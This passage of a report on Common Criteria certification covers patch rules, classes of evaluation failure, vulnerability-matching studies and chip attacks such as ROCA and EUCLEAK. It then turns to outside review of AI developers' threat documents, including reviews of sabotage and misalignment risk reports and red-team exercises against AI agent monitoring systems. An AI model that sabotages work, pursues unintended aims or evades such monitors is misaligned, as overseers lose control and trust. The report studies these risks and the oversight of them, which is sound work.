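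Annex IV.4 of the original regulation offers a way round the delay. A vendor can have its patching process assessed as part of the first evaluation, and can then release some patches without waiting for approval. It has five working days to take the next step:

- If the patch affects only functions outside the target of evaluation, the vendor reports it, and the certificate does not change.
- If the patch is a minor change that the vendor had specified in advance, the laboratory reviews it, and the certification body decides whether to issue a new version of the certificate.
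- If the patch fixes a confirmed vulnerability with critical effects, the vendor sends it to the laboratory for re-evaluation and may distribute it to customers at the same time.

The USB drive's firmware would probably qualify under the last rule, provided that the vendor had built in a secure update mechanism and paid the laboratory to examine it. If a flaw is serious but not critical and fixing it requires a major change, the fix goes through the ordinary review, so customers may wait longer for it than for a fix to a worse flaw.

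Attacks can also improve while the product stays the same. Annex IV.2 provides for a re-assessment in this case, in which the original laboratory repeats the affected work, chiefly the vulnerability analysis. Using the same laboratory saves money because its evaluators already know the product, but it also means that no new evaluators look for attacks the first ones may have missed.

Under the scheme, the European Commission now also requires the certification report to describe threats that the evaluated functions do not counter, "if deemed relevant" to a potential user. Buyers could then learn about an attack missing from the threat statement, but only if someone in the process has thought of it and considers it relevant. ENISA's *Documents* page already has the certificate, report and Security Target for individual products. The certification mark must carry a QR code that links to the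 certificate's current status. This answers one of Bakhtina's complaints, that a buyer cannot tell from a certification document whether the certificate is still active.

### Patel's nine kinds of failure

Patel's October 2026 study, on which earlier sections have drawn, sorts recurring problems into nine classes that follow the life of an evaluation.

| Class | What goes wrong | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
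| E1 Scope | The boundary is too wide, too narrow, or leaves too much to the environment | Published records |
| E2 Profile | The product lacks something the profile requires, such as local storage for audit logs | Published records |
| E3 Claims | The product does not behave as its Security Target describes | Laboratory experience |
| E4 Evidence | Documents or test records do not support a verdict | Laboratory experience |
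| E5 Cryptography | The vendor cannot account for algorithms or random numbers from its suppliers | Published records |
| E6 Coverage | Evaluators test some requirements much less thoroughly than others | Laboratory experience |
| E7 Vulnerability analysis | Buyers mistake a limited search for a determined attack | Published records |
| E8 Guidance | Administrators cannot reach or keep the evaluated configuration by following the manual | Laboratory experience |
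| E9 Drift | The product and its settings change after the certificate is issued | Published records |

The study draws on published records and on Patel's own experience at one US laboratory between 2019 and 2021. The records are the standard, NIAP's profiles and rulings, Security Targets, certification reports and earlier research. Patel found published examples for the classes that rest on experience, but client confidentiality prevents him from describing the cases he saw, so readers cannot check them. He makes no claim about how often any failure happens, so the study is good evidence that these problems exist and of how they arise, but not of how many certified products have them.

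Buyers are least likely to suspect gaps in coverage, and the certificate records the same pass however well a requirement could be tested. When a device acts as a server, the evaluator connects to it from a laboratory computer and can vary every detail of the connection. When it acts as a client, the device has to start the connection, and Patel sometimes had to copy test tools onto it to make that possible. Other requirements cover how the device responds to failures, such as refusing to start after a failed self-test. If nobody can cause the failure from outside, the evaluator may have to test a special build from the vendor, which is not quite the product that customers buy. Evaluators also test requirements one at a time, so they can miss a fault that appears only when two functions interact.

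Problems in the guidance class explain much of why so few customers run the evaluated configuration. Patel describes manuals with missing steps, settings that are lost at a restart, and instructions that administrators never see because the vendor puts them in a Common Criteria supplement instead of the ordinary manual. SUSE's general documentation likewise refers readers elsewhere for how to install and configure the evaluated system. Patel writes that where the supplement and the ordinary manual differ, the certificate describes a configuration "almost nobody runs". He has not counted, but the restrictions on the SUSE system make this easy to believe.

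Administrators who do reach the evaluated configuration tend to leave it through small, reasonable decisions or oversights. They enable an old encryption method for one customer, or forget to switch off a troubleshooting setting. Nothing on the device or the certificate changes to warn them. Patel says that watching for drift is nobody's job. Article 27 of the EUCC now requires vendors to monitor their products for vulnerabilities, but watching the settings on customers' devices is still nobody's job.

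Bakhtina reaches a similar conclusion from a database of certificates. She says most people take "certified" to mean that someone has verified that a product meets all the necessary criteria for its type, when it has met the criteria the vendor claimed, within the scope the vendor defined. A certificate is also a snapshot, she says, and in her team's data most of the vulnerabilities matched to certified products other than smart cards became public after certification. Patel's account of drift relies partly on the same team's research, so their accounts are not fully independent. BSI likewise states on the SUSE certificate that the certificate is neither an endorsement nor a warranty.

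Patel thinks vendors could prevent seven of the nine failures by preparing better. He blames the other two, vulnerability analysis and drift, on the scheme's design, because evaluators have limited time and certify a product as it is at one moment.

### Certifying the update process

One response to drift is to certify a vendor's process for producing software as well as a single version of it. Patel raises this for products that change weekly or daily, because customers will have replaced the evaluated build by the time a months-long evaluation ends. An evaluator would examine the development and release process, then test a sample of the builds it produces.

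Suppose a vendor releases 52 builds a year and a laboratory tests four of them, chosen at random. If only one build has a serious fault, the chance that the laboratory tests that build is 4/52, or about 8%. If the fault is present in 26 builds, the chance that the laboratory tests at least one of them rises to about 94%. Sampling would therefore suit faults that persist, but it would usually miss a fault confined to one release. The laboratory would also have to recognise the fault when testing an affected build.

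The EUCC's patch rules are a limited version of this idea, but they still start from a named product. The SUSE evaluation also included a requirement on timely security updates, ALC_TSU_EXT.1. The European agreement under which other countries accept the certificate does not cover that requirement, so foreign agencies need not credit SUSE for it.

Patel's other suggestion is to certify a small, stable core and let the rest of the product change. The EUCC already rewards this, because a patch outside the target of evaluation needs only a report. But a vendor that wanted to avoid scrutiny would also choose a small core. If the core of a firewall left out remote administration, the vendor could patch that function quickly, but no laboratory would have examined it. Patel concludes that neither approach yet has a version that a scheme could run.

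### A command that reports the settings

Patel's top-rated remedy is a command that shows an administrator whether the device is in its evaluated configuration. Cryptographic modules have had similar indicators for years, and some vendors already supply checking tools. On the SUSE server, a command could compare the ten package versions with BSI's list, check the remote-login settings, look for a graphical interface and identify the hardware. With little effort, it would help administrators who haven't read the supplement and catch troubleshooting settings that someone forgot to change back.

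The command could not establish whether the users are hostile or the administrators careless, so a favourable result would cover only the certificate conditions that software can measure. It is suited to finding honest mistakes rather than intrusions, since it runs on the machine it checks and an intruder with administrator rights might alter the result.

Patches are the bigger difficulty. A yes-or-no check would fail a server with this week's kernel and pass one that nobody had updated since February 2026. If auditors demanded a "yes", administrators would have a reason to put off security updates. The command would have to report settings and versions separately, so that an auditor could accept a newer kernel and still object to a weak encryption method. The vendor would also have to state which updates preserve the evaluated configuration, as Patel recommends, and the certification body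 would have to agree.

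## Whether certified products are more secure

Buyers want to know whether products that pass an evaluation have fewer exploitable flaws than products that never went through one, but nobody has measured this directly. The closest work comes from the Masaryk University group that builds the sec-certs database. In their conference talk *Analyzing the security certifications landscape*, Jančár, Švenda and colleagues (2022) started with the question of whether certification helps security, then replaced it with the easier question of whether higher assurance levels correlate with fewer or less severe vulnerabilities.

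### Matching certificates to known flaws

Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023), in *sec-certs*, worked through the whole public archive in four steps:

1. They downloaded the official list of certified products, with 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates, and the certification reports, Security Targets and maintenance reports that go with them.
2. They converted the documents to text and searched it with 472 patterns for items such as certificate numbers, assurance requirements and cryptographic algorithms.
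3. They compared the title of each certificate with the product names in the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue of publicly known flaws. The vendor had to be identical, the version numbers had to agree and the rest of the name had to be similar enough.
4. For each match, they collected every flaw that the catalogue lists for that product.

For example, the catalogue lists version 1.02.013 of Infineon's RSA library, and the title of one Infineon chip's certificate includes that library and version. Two of the researchers checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand and found 89% correct.

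The method linked 3,114 vulnerabilities to 362 certified products, about 7% of the archive. That percentage is hard to interpret, because the researchers found a catalogue name for only 684 certificates, and more than half of those had a known flaw. Products often get a name in the catalogue because someone has reported a flaw in them, so the 684 are not a fair sample either. In the 2022 talk, the group counted 615 affected certificates out of 5,107, or 12%. The count evidently depends a good deal on the matching method.

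About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after the product's certification date. The other 41% were already public. That looks worse for the laboratories, because evaluators have to search public sources at every assurance level. But a vendor may have patched the certified version without changing the version number that the researchers matched. The most common weaknesses were buffer overflows, poor input checking and leaks of sensitive information, much as in open-source software.

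The matching misses flaws that nobody reports to the catalogue, which smart-card makers rarely use, and affected products that a catalogue entry leaves out. It also overcounts, because the researchers could not tell whether a flaw lay inside the target of evaluation and so included flaws in functions that no laboratory had examined. They defend this by arguing that most customers expect the certificate to cover the whole product.

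The gap for smart cards is the most serious. The researchers found only two distinct vulnerabilities in smart cards, affecting 23 certificates, and excluded the category from the rest of the analysis. Yet smart cards account for about a third of all certificates, according to the sec-certs database, and 72% of the active ones at EAL4 or above. The comparison of assurance levels therefore leaves out most of the products certified at high levels.

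### Assurance levels and severity

For the remaining products, Janovsky and colleagues calculated the rank correlation of each assurance requirement's level with the number of vulnerabilities published while the certificate was valid, and with their average severity score. A correlation of −1 would mean that a higher level always goes with a lower value, and 0 would mean no relation.

| Requirement | Number of vulnerabilities | Average severity |
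|---|---|---|
| EAL (the whole package) | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| AVA_VAN (vulnerability analysis) | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| ALC_CMS (what the vendor keeps under version control) | −0.07 | −0.35 |
| ATE_COV (how much the vendor's tests cover) | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| ALC_FLR (how the vendor fixes reported flaws) | +0.06 | +0.14 |

The level of vulnerability analysis makes almost no difference to the number of flaws. Its relation with severity is clearer, with a correlation of −0.34. Janovsky and colleagues call this strong, but it means that the level accounts for about 12% of the variation in severity ranks (0.34² ≈ 0.12). Average severity can be calculated only for products with at least one known flaw, and the published p-values imply that this result rests on about 180 certificates. In the 2022 talk, the correlations with the assurance level were −0.12 for the number of flaws and −0.15 for severity.

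Even a stable correlation could have several explanations. Version control predicts severity as well as attack testing does, which suggests that the levels partly reflect what kind of company seeks them. Product type probably matters too. The severity score depends partly on how an attacker reaches the product, so a flaw in a device that an attacker must steal first scores lower than one in a web server. Swissbit's *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* (2024), for example, gives only 4.9 out of 10 to a flaw that lets a thief extract the private key from the company's security keys.

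In the last row of the table, vendors that commit themselves to handling flaw reports have slightly more recorded vulnerabilities. The researchers say they found no positive associations, but they tested only for negative ones. A test for positive ones would have found this one significant at their own threshold. The most likely reason for the association is that these vendors publish more of their flaws. If so, a short list of vulnerabilities may just as easily mean that the vendor publishes few flaws as that the product is secure.

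The researchers also read 25 maintenance updates for products with vulnerabilities published after certification. In one update, issued three years after the certificate, the vendor fixed three flaws that had been public before the laboratory finished its evaluation. In another, the vendor left a vulnerable feature in the product and changed the manual so that customers would keep it switched off. Several vendors argued that the flaw lay outside the target of evaluation and gave their reasons in a document that the schemes do not publish.

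### One component, many certificates

The group's later papers study how flaws spread between products. A smart card usually combines a certified chip, a certified cryptographic library and an application, and the laboratory evaluating the card relies on the earlier evaluations of the chip and library. Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) mapped these links in *Chain of trust* by searching each product's documents for other products' certificate numbers. They classified 400 of the references by hand, then trained a model to distinguish reused components from predecessors. About 62% of smart cards reuse another certified product, compared with 3% of products unrelated to smart cards. The most widely reused chip supports 77 other certified products and contains the RSA library that caused the ROCA vulnerability.

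*Revisiting the analysis of references among Common Criteria certified products* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2025) extended the map of references among certified products and added trends in assurance levels and validity periods. The most recent figures come from *sec-certs*, a March 2026 talk by Matyas and Svenda (2026). Ten products, mostly chips with cryptographic functions, are in use in 16% of all active smart cards, and a flaw in the cryptography of a widely reused product would reach about 70% of the products that depend on it. Products with more dependants also tend to have higher assurance levels. That is sensible, since a fault in them does the most damage, but it also means that a single missed flaw in a highly evaluated chip can undermine dozens of certificates, as has happened more than once.

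### ROCA, 2017

ROCA was a fault in the way Infineon's library generated RSA key pairs. The keys followed a pattern, and for some key lengths anyone who had the public key could work out the private one without physical access to the device. The fault affected more than a billion devices, including the chips in Estonia's identity cards.

The library was part of the certified product, as an optional component of chips such as the M7892. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) includes an inventory of Infineon certificates, which shows that laboratories evaluated these chips at AVA_VAN.5, the highest level of vulnerability analysis. The threat statement covered the harm, because an attacker recovering private keys is the most basic threat to a product that stores them. It is less certain that the statement covered the cause, because the standard excludes the mathematical quality of cryptographic algorithms,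 and this fault lay in the mathematics of choosing the keys. A laboratory could have confirmed that the library followed its design without checking whether the design was sound. Outsiders can't tell whether this happened without the laboratories' reports. But the pattern was visible in the public keys, so a laboratory could have found it by generating enough keys and looking for regularities.

The certificates did little to help warn customers. In June 2017 an Austrian health-service provider sent EU governments a notice naming two affected card products and a weakness in an RSA library, but not the chip manufacturer. Janovsky and colleagues found more than a hundred certificates linked to those two products, but none was for the Estonian card, which used a different chip with the same library. Estonia's government learned of the problem only in early September, shortly before local elections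 in which people could vote online with the card. The vulnerability catalogue's entry for the weakness listed mostly laptops.

The chip itself stayed certified. Roche lists five certificates under one of the M7892's numbers between 2012 and 2020, the last at EAL6+. He records the version of the elliptic-curve library for them but does not say how the certification body dealt with the RSA fault.

### TPM-Fail and Minerva, 2020

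TPM-Fail and Minerva both concern ECDSA, an elliptic-curve signature scheme. For each signature, the chip generates a new secret number, called the nonce. If the signing time depends on the nonce, an attacker who times enough signatures can recover the private key.

The TPM-Fail timing attacks affected several trusted platform modules (TPMs), the chips that hold a computer's keys, including a certified STMicroelectronics chip. Janovsky and colleagues describe the products in all these cases as having high assurance levels, but do not give the level for this one. Evaluators must consider monitoring attacks, which include timing attacks, from AVA_VAN.2 upwards, so the evaluation should have covered them. The discoverers named one affected certificate, but Janovsky and colleagues found six by searching for the chip's name and firmware versions, so the flaw had probably got through several evaluations.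 They do not say what the certification body did with any of the six certificates.

The Masaryk group found the Minerva flaw while testing implementations of elliptic-curve cryptography. It affected five software libraries and a smart card, Athena IDProtect, which had a Common Criteria certificate from 2012. The card used a certified cryptographic toolbox from Atmel. Atmel's Security Target describes a secure set of functions, protected against attacks that measure the chip's power use, and a fast set without that protection. Based on the card's documents, its developer probably called the fast functions by mistake.

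The toolbox's evaluation was accurate within its limits, because the vendor had told developers which functions lacked protection. The laboratory that evaluated the card should have checked whether the card used those functions. It may have relied on the toolbox's certificate for the cryptography, but the public documents do not show whether it did.

According to Jančár and colleagues, a few emails were enough for the disclosure to the maintainers of the software libraries, who could look at their source code. Disclosure for the card was harder because there was no source code to inspect and Athena no longer existed. NXP, which had bought Athena, notified the customers it knew of and pointed to the Atmel library without giving details. The researchers used the certificates to find out who else might be affected, and later found 32 that refer directly to products with the vulnerable firmware.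 They do not mention a withdrawn certificate in either of their accounts.

### EUCLEAK, 2024

Thomas Roche of NinjaLab, a French company that tests secure chips, found another fault in ECDSA signing, in Infineon's elliptic-curve library. It had been there for 14 years and went undetected in about 80 evaluations, at AVA_VAN.4 for TPMs and AVA_VAN.5 for the other chips.

An ECDSA signature on a message with hash h consists of two public numbers, r and s. Anyone who also knows the nonce k can compute the private key d:

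d = r⁻¹(ks − h) mod N,

where N is a public constant. To sign, the chip has to calculate the inverse of k, and each step of Infineon's method took a time that depended on the numbers in it. Infineon had added a countermeasure, multiplying k by a random mask first, but the mask was short enough for an attacker to try every value. Its eventual fix was to make the mask as long as the numbers it protects.

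Roche first bought a programmable smart card with a similar chip so that he could load his own keys and compare the signals with the right answers. He then attacked a YubiKey, a popular security key for logging in to websites. He had learned which library the YubiKey used from a Security Target for a French CSPN evaluation. The attacker has to open the case and hold a probe over the chip for a few minutes. The equipment costs about €10,000, and the calculations took about a day.

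The threat statement clearly covered this attack. BSI's 2024 certificate for one of the chip families on Roche's list claims conformance to Eurosmart's 2014 profile, which includes an attacker who exploits information that the chip leaks during use. The evaluators also had advantages that Roche lacked, above all the source code. They may have missed the flaw partly because specialists thought the method was safe. Roche quotes a statement in a 2020 paper that no published attack on the method was known, and he believes his is the first.

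The 80 evaluations were also probably not independent attempts to find the flaw. Janovsky and colleagues note that the same laboratory usually does both the first evaluation and the yearly re-evaluations, and laboratories reuse earlier results. If each evaluation had an independent 5% chance of finding the flaw, the probability that all 80 would miss it would be 0.95⁸⁰, or less than 2%, so either the chance was much lower than 5% or the evaluations were not independent.

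The certification bodies responded more visibly than in the earlier cases:

- **April 2024:** Roche told Infineon, Yubico (the maker of the YubiKey), and the French and German authorities.
- **May:** Yubico switched to its own library. Customers cannot update the firmware on keys they already own.
- **July:** Infineon had a working patch.
- **September:** Roche published. BSI said that German identity documents did not use the affected combination of chip and library, as reported in heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack*.
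- **Later in 2024:** BSI issued three new certificates for TPMs with updated software and was still analysing other products, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*.

In 2026 BSI certified another of the affected chip families under the EUCC, again with AVA_VAN.5.

EUCLEAK is also an example of a flaw that the matching method could miss. The catalogue entry, reproduced in GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2024-45678* (2024), lists only two Yubico product lines, with a note that other uses of the Infineon library "may also be affected". A search by product name would therefore probably miss the certified chips. NinjaLab asked for the description to be corrected, and the request was still pending when NinjaLab last updated its page.

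### Three kinds of failure

A certified product can turn out to be vulnerable for three reasons, each with a different remedy. The threat document may have omitted the threat, it may have included the threat but the attack required a more capable attacker than the evaluation tested against, or the evaluators may have missed an attack that the evaluation covered.

| Kind of failure | Cases | What might have prevented it |
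|---|---|---|
| Threat absent | Network camera; fast functions in the Atmel toolbox | A different threat statement or boundary |
| Outside the tested attacker | EUCLEAK on TPMs, on one way of scoring it | A higher level of vulnerability analysis |
| Covered and missed | EUCLEAK on other chips; TPM-Fail; Minerva on the card; probably ROCA | Better tests, or different evaluators |

The clearest example of the first kind is a series of network cameras for which Hikvision, a Chinese manufacturer, obtained a Norwegian certificate. According to the certification report, which Janovsky and colleagues quote, attackers "have no chance to connect any malicious devices" to the cameras' local network. The laboratory therefore probably never tested the network interface, which most real attackers would use.

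A vendor can also create this kind of failure afterwards. The assignment for Laurenyuk's 2026 thesis, *Analysis and search for problematic certificates in Common Criteria*, describes a Samsung chip that France certified in October 2021 and again in 2022. According to the second report, the evaluators had reduced the scope after someone identified a vulnerability. The new certificate is accurate, but a buyer who does not compare the two reports could take it for a routine renewal.

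The border between the second kind and the third depends on how the evaluator scores the attack. On the general scale, EUCLEAK scores 11 points before counting time: 6 for an expert, 0 for public knowledge, 1 for a few minutes' access and 4 for specialised equipment. Roche's project lasted two years, with long pauses. If the actual work took between two and three months, time adds 10 points and the total is 21, which is rated High. The chips evaluated at AVA_VAN.5 should then have failed, while the TPMs at AVA_VAN.4 would have passed because they were tested only against weaker attackers. If the full two years count, the total is 30 and every chip passes. Smart-card laboratories use an adapted scale, so these totals are only illustrative.

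Whichever figure was right in 2024, it has fallen since. An expert who follows the published method and needs less than a month scores 4 + 11 = 15, or Moderate. At that score, the TPMs would fail too. Others have already begun to follow the method. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how a client asked the security company NCC Group to reproduce the attack in late 2024.

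The PIN terminals that Cambridge researchers tapped with a paperclip also belong to the third kind, though no certification body had reviewed them. The number of cases in each row doesn't show how common each kind is, because researchers are more likely to publish attacks on chips built to resist them than attacks on a camera whose certificate excluded the network. The maintenance updates in which vendors ruled flaws out of scope suggest that the first kind is common among ordinary products.

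### Flaws fixed before certification

All this evidence counts failures. It leaves out the flaws that evaluators find and vendors repair before certification, which are recorded in confidential reports. NIAP officials estimated an average of two or three fixes per evaluation. If that held for all 5,356 certificates in the sec-certs study, evaluators would have prompted between about 10,700 and 16,100 fixes, several times the 3,114 vulnerabilities that the researchers matched. This calculation is crude, because it relies on an estimated average and some of the fixes may have been trivial. Still, the unseen benefit could easily be larger than the visible failures.

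Evaluation may also improve products that never get certified, because a vendor that abandons an evaluation after the laboratory finds a serious fault may still repair it. Such products never appear in the archive. The schemes could partly show how much evaluation improves products by publishing yearly totals of the exploitable flaws their laboratories found, by product type and assurance level, without revealing confidential details.

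### The missing comparison group

To know whether certification helps, a researcher would also need to know how similar uncertified products fare. Janovsky and colleagues compare certified products only with one another, so their correlations cannot show that certified products are safer than uncertified ones. At most, they could show that more evaluation goes with less severe flaws among certified products.

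Minerva found the same flaw in a certified card and five software libraries. But the researchers chose which products to test, and six are too few to establish a rate. A larger comparison would have to account for biases in both directions. Certified products tend to come from big, experienced vendors, whose products might have had fewer flaws even without certification. Certified products also protect valuable targets, so more researchers examine them and more of their flaws become public.

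The archive is big enough for a proper study. If 10% of uncertified products and 7% of certified ones had a serious flaw within two years of release, a study would need about 1,350 products in each group to meet the usual standards of a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would be hard to find 1,350 uncertified products of the same types and ages with equally thorough flaw records, because the vulnerability catalogue lists products mainly because someone has reported flaws in them.

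Planting flaws would avoid the need for a comparison group. A certification body could give several laboratories a product with, say, 20 planted flaws of varying difficulty and count how many each one found. If the laboratories found nearly all the flaws that an attacker at the stated level could use, buyers would have a reason to trust the testing. The experiment would measure only the third kind of failure, because the laboratories would still be working from a threat statement that somebody else had written.

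## How outsiders review AI threat documents today

As of December 2026, no scheme certifies an AI developer's threat document. Standards bodies and laboratories are adapting the Common Criteria to products that contain AI, but the threats they consider are attacks on the product. A handful of outside organisations review AI developers' risk reports and publish opinions on them. These two efforts overlap little, so a company could earn a security certificate for an AI system without any outsider examining what harm the model might help someone do.

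### Common Criteria for products that contain AI

On 1 October 2026, speakers at the scheme's annual conference in Rome presented a modular Protection Profile for machine-learning systems of any kind. Their abstract, ICCC's *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (2026), proposes ordinary vulnerability analysis and penetration testing of the assets that only an AI system has, in contrast to the usual approach, in which evaluators try to exploit the model itself. Under this proposal, a laboratory might try to replace the file that holds the trained model, much as it would try to install a compromised update on a network switch. Laboratories already have the skills for this, so it is probably the quickest way to bring AI into the scheme. However, it may give less attention to inputs that fool a model, the attacks most specific to AI.

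The speakers take their assets from prEN 18282, a draft European standard on the cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems, the EU's term for AI in sensitive areas such as hiring and policing. According to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the entry for the draft from the European standards committee CEN, the standard covers data poisoning (tampering with training data), model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components), adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model err), attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. CEN intends the standard to give objective criteria for deciding whether a defence achieves its goal, which the Common Criteria methodology lacks. The public enquiry ran from 15 May to 14 July 2026, and a formal vote follows.

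A learned component is hard to evaluate because nobody wrote down the function it performs. An evaluator can enter ten wrong PINs into the encrypted USB drive and see whether it locks. But a door camera trained on photographs to admit only employees contains no rule that an evaluator could look up and test. Trying every input is impossible, since even a black-and-white image of 28 × 28 pixels can take 2^784 forms, or about 10^236.

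The evaluator can estimate an error rate instead. If the camera turns away 3,000 randomly chosen strangers, the evaluator can be about 95% confident that it would admit fewer than 1 in 1,000. A camera that admits 1 in 1,000 would get through 3,000 trials without admitting anyone only about 5% of the time (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05). But attackers do not behave like random strangers. A particular pattern printed on a pair of glasses might open the door every time, and the 3,000 trials would not reveal it.

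The laboratory's error rate also goes out of date if the vendor retrains the camera's model every month, because customers no longer use the version the laboratory tested. Patel lists AI components, cloud services and continuous delivery among the scheme's open problems.

Even a perfect security evaluation would leave out dangerous capabilities. Most of the attacks that prEN 18282 covers interfere with the AI system or extract secrets from it. Someone with a valid account who asks a chatbot for help with a biological weapon may do neither. The model works as its developer built it, and the victims are people who never used the product. A Common Criteria document could list this as a threat, but the Common Criteria catalogue of functional requirements was not designed to counter it.

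### What developers must put in writing

AI developers write their own documents about dangerous capabilities, and governments have begun to regulate the contents. The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out one way to comply. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied to developers since 1 January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

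| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Company-wide document | Safety and Security Framework | Frontier AI framework, which the company must publish |
| Document for each model | Model Report, which goes to the EU's AI Office | Transparency report, which the company must publish |
| Threats | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; any others the company identifies | Help with the same kinds of weapon; cyberattacks or serious crimes by a model without meaningful human oversight; a model evading control |
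| Outside assessors | Must test the model, with two exceptions | Not compulsory; the company reports how far it used them |

The Code is stricter than the Common Criteria about the threat list. A signatory has to consider all four named risks, follow a set process to look for others, and write scenarios for each risk it identifies. Outside evaluators test the model for the risks on the list but need not review the list itself. A signatory can also skip outside evaluation if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process, or if an early search found nobody qualified. Signatories publish summaries of these documents only when necessary to assess or reduce a systemic risk, so the AI Office may be the only outside reader of the full text.

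SB 53 covers catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It does not require an outside assessment. A large developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties, but one that uses none could apparently comply by saying so. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and can be fined up to $1 million for a violation. A developer that redacts a published document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

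### METR's reviews of Anthropic's threat documents

The most detailed public record of outside review concerns Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. METR, a Californian non-profit that measures what advanced AI models can do, has published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025. In one review, METR objected that the report left out a route to harm.

Part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report concerned the automation of AI research, which might let a developer produce more dangerous models faster than anyone could prepare for them. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed little catastrophic risk of this kind, and it gave the reviewers non-public evidence along with the report. On 8 May, METR (2026) concluded that the argument did not adequately support Anthropic's claim.

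METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) gives two of the reasons. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey, and METR's earlier research had found it hard to get estimates that match what happens from similar surveys. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

No Common Criteria work unit would have required an evaluator to look for that omission. Anthropic could have been right that no model can replace its researchers and still have left this route open. If AI doubled the pace of research without replacing anybody, a safety team that had counted on twelve months before the next generation of models would have six.

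METR reviewed the report as it stood on 27 April, then wrote a second review that took account of Anthropic's planned changes. It published both, with an appendix on the differences, and the second still contains the objection about the overlooked route. Unlike readers of a Security Target's revision history, METR's readers can see the objection itself and judge whether the developer answered it.

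METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 twice. The report covers the risk that the model's own actions contribute to a later catastrophe. The first review was of the 11 February version, and the second was of a revision that METR received on 3 March. The reviewers for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) worked from an unredacted report and other materials. They judged whether the information was adequate separately from whether the analysis was rigorous. They found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, but they wanted more analysis in some places.

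The pilot for these exercises covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts, internal materials, written answers and staff interviews. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible. These findings from both sabotage reviews are about the case Anthropic had made, not about missing threats.

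Anthropic has since claimed that its threat list is sufficient, which lets a reviewer ask for the evidence. The August 2026 edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case about misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developer did not intend, on eight numbered claims, the seventh of which is "Threat modeling is sufficient". A Security Target contains no such claim. Anthropic devotes about two pages to this claim and about twelve to the claim that severe misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely to have escaped notice.

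*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses that section for METR. The reviewers had only Anthropic's internal version of the report to work from and describe their review as relatively lightweight. They were therefore in much the same position as an evaluator checking a Security Target.

METR had far more material on automated research. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic shared a private version of the August report and extensive internal data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR could hardly have raised this disagreement with any confidence from the public report,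 because it concerns facts inside the company.

### Kinds of review and levels of assurance

In Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI divides outside work by purpose:

- In confirmation, the assessor checks the developer's own work. This can mean repeating a test, examining whether a test measures what it should, or following the whole chain of reasoning from evidence to safety conclusion, which the Forum calls a holistic review.
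- In robustness testing, the assessor applies methods of its own, including attacks on the model's safeguards.
- In supplementation, the assessor adds skills or staff that the developer lacks, for instance in biology.

METR's reviews of the risk reports are mostly holistic, but it has also tested the robustness of the safeguards that such reports rely on. According to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks early in 2026 attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents. In October METR reported on a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out with Redwood Research, another safety organisation. New vulnerabilities were found in both exercises. OpenAI describes the outside testing of its GPT-5 model similarly, as open-ended work in which laboratories used their own methods on subjects such as deception and offensive hacking.

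The Forum expects a holistic reviewer to look for weak inferences, unstated assumptions and incomplete arguments, so such a reviewer could well find a missing threat. However, the developer decides whether and when to commission this kind of review, and how deep it should go. It could instead ask someone to repeat a single test, which the Forum recommends when a model falls just short of a dangerous capability threshold. Repeating the test would check the score but not whether the threshold was in the right place. The Forum also acknowledges that no technical standards exist for these assessments, which makes it hard to compare different assessors' results.

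Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditor does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company, and mainly assesses a particular system | The best current practice; recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and assesses risk across the company | Recommended soon for the most advanced developers |
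| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted and covers more of the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

An auditor accepts fewer assumptions as the AAL rises, whereas a Common Criteria laboratory still assumes at EAL6 that the USB drive's host computer is clean.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to look beyond the company's own document. Auditors would cover four categories of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. In each, they would verify the company's claims and judge its practices against its policies, regulations and industry best practice. The regulations and best practice would give auditors something external to compare the threat document with, as a Protection Profile does for a Security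 Target. Each finding would state its assumptions and lapse automatically when a key one stopped being true, whereas EUCC certificates do not lapse in this way.

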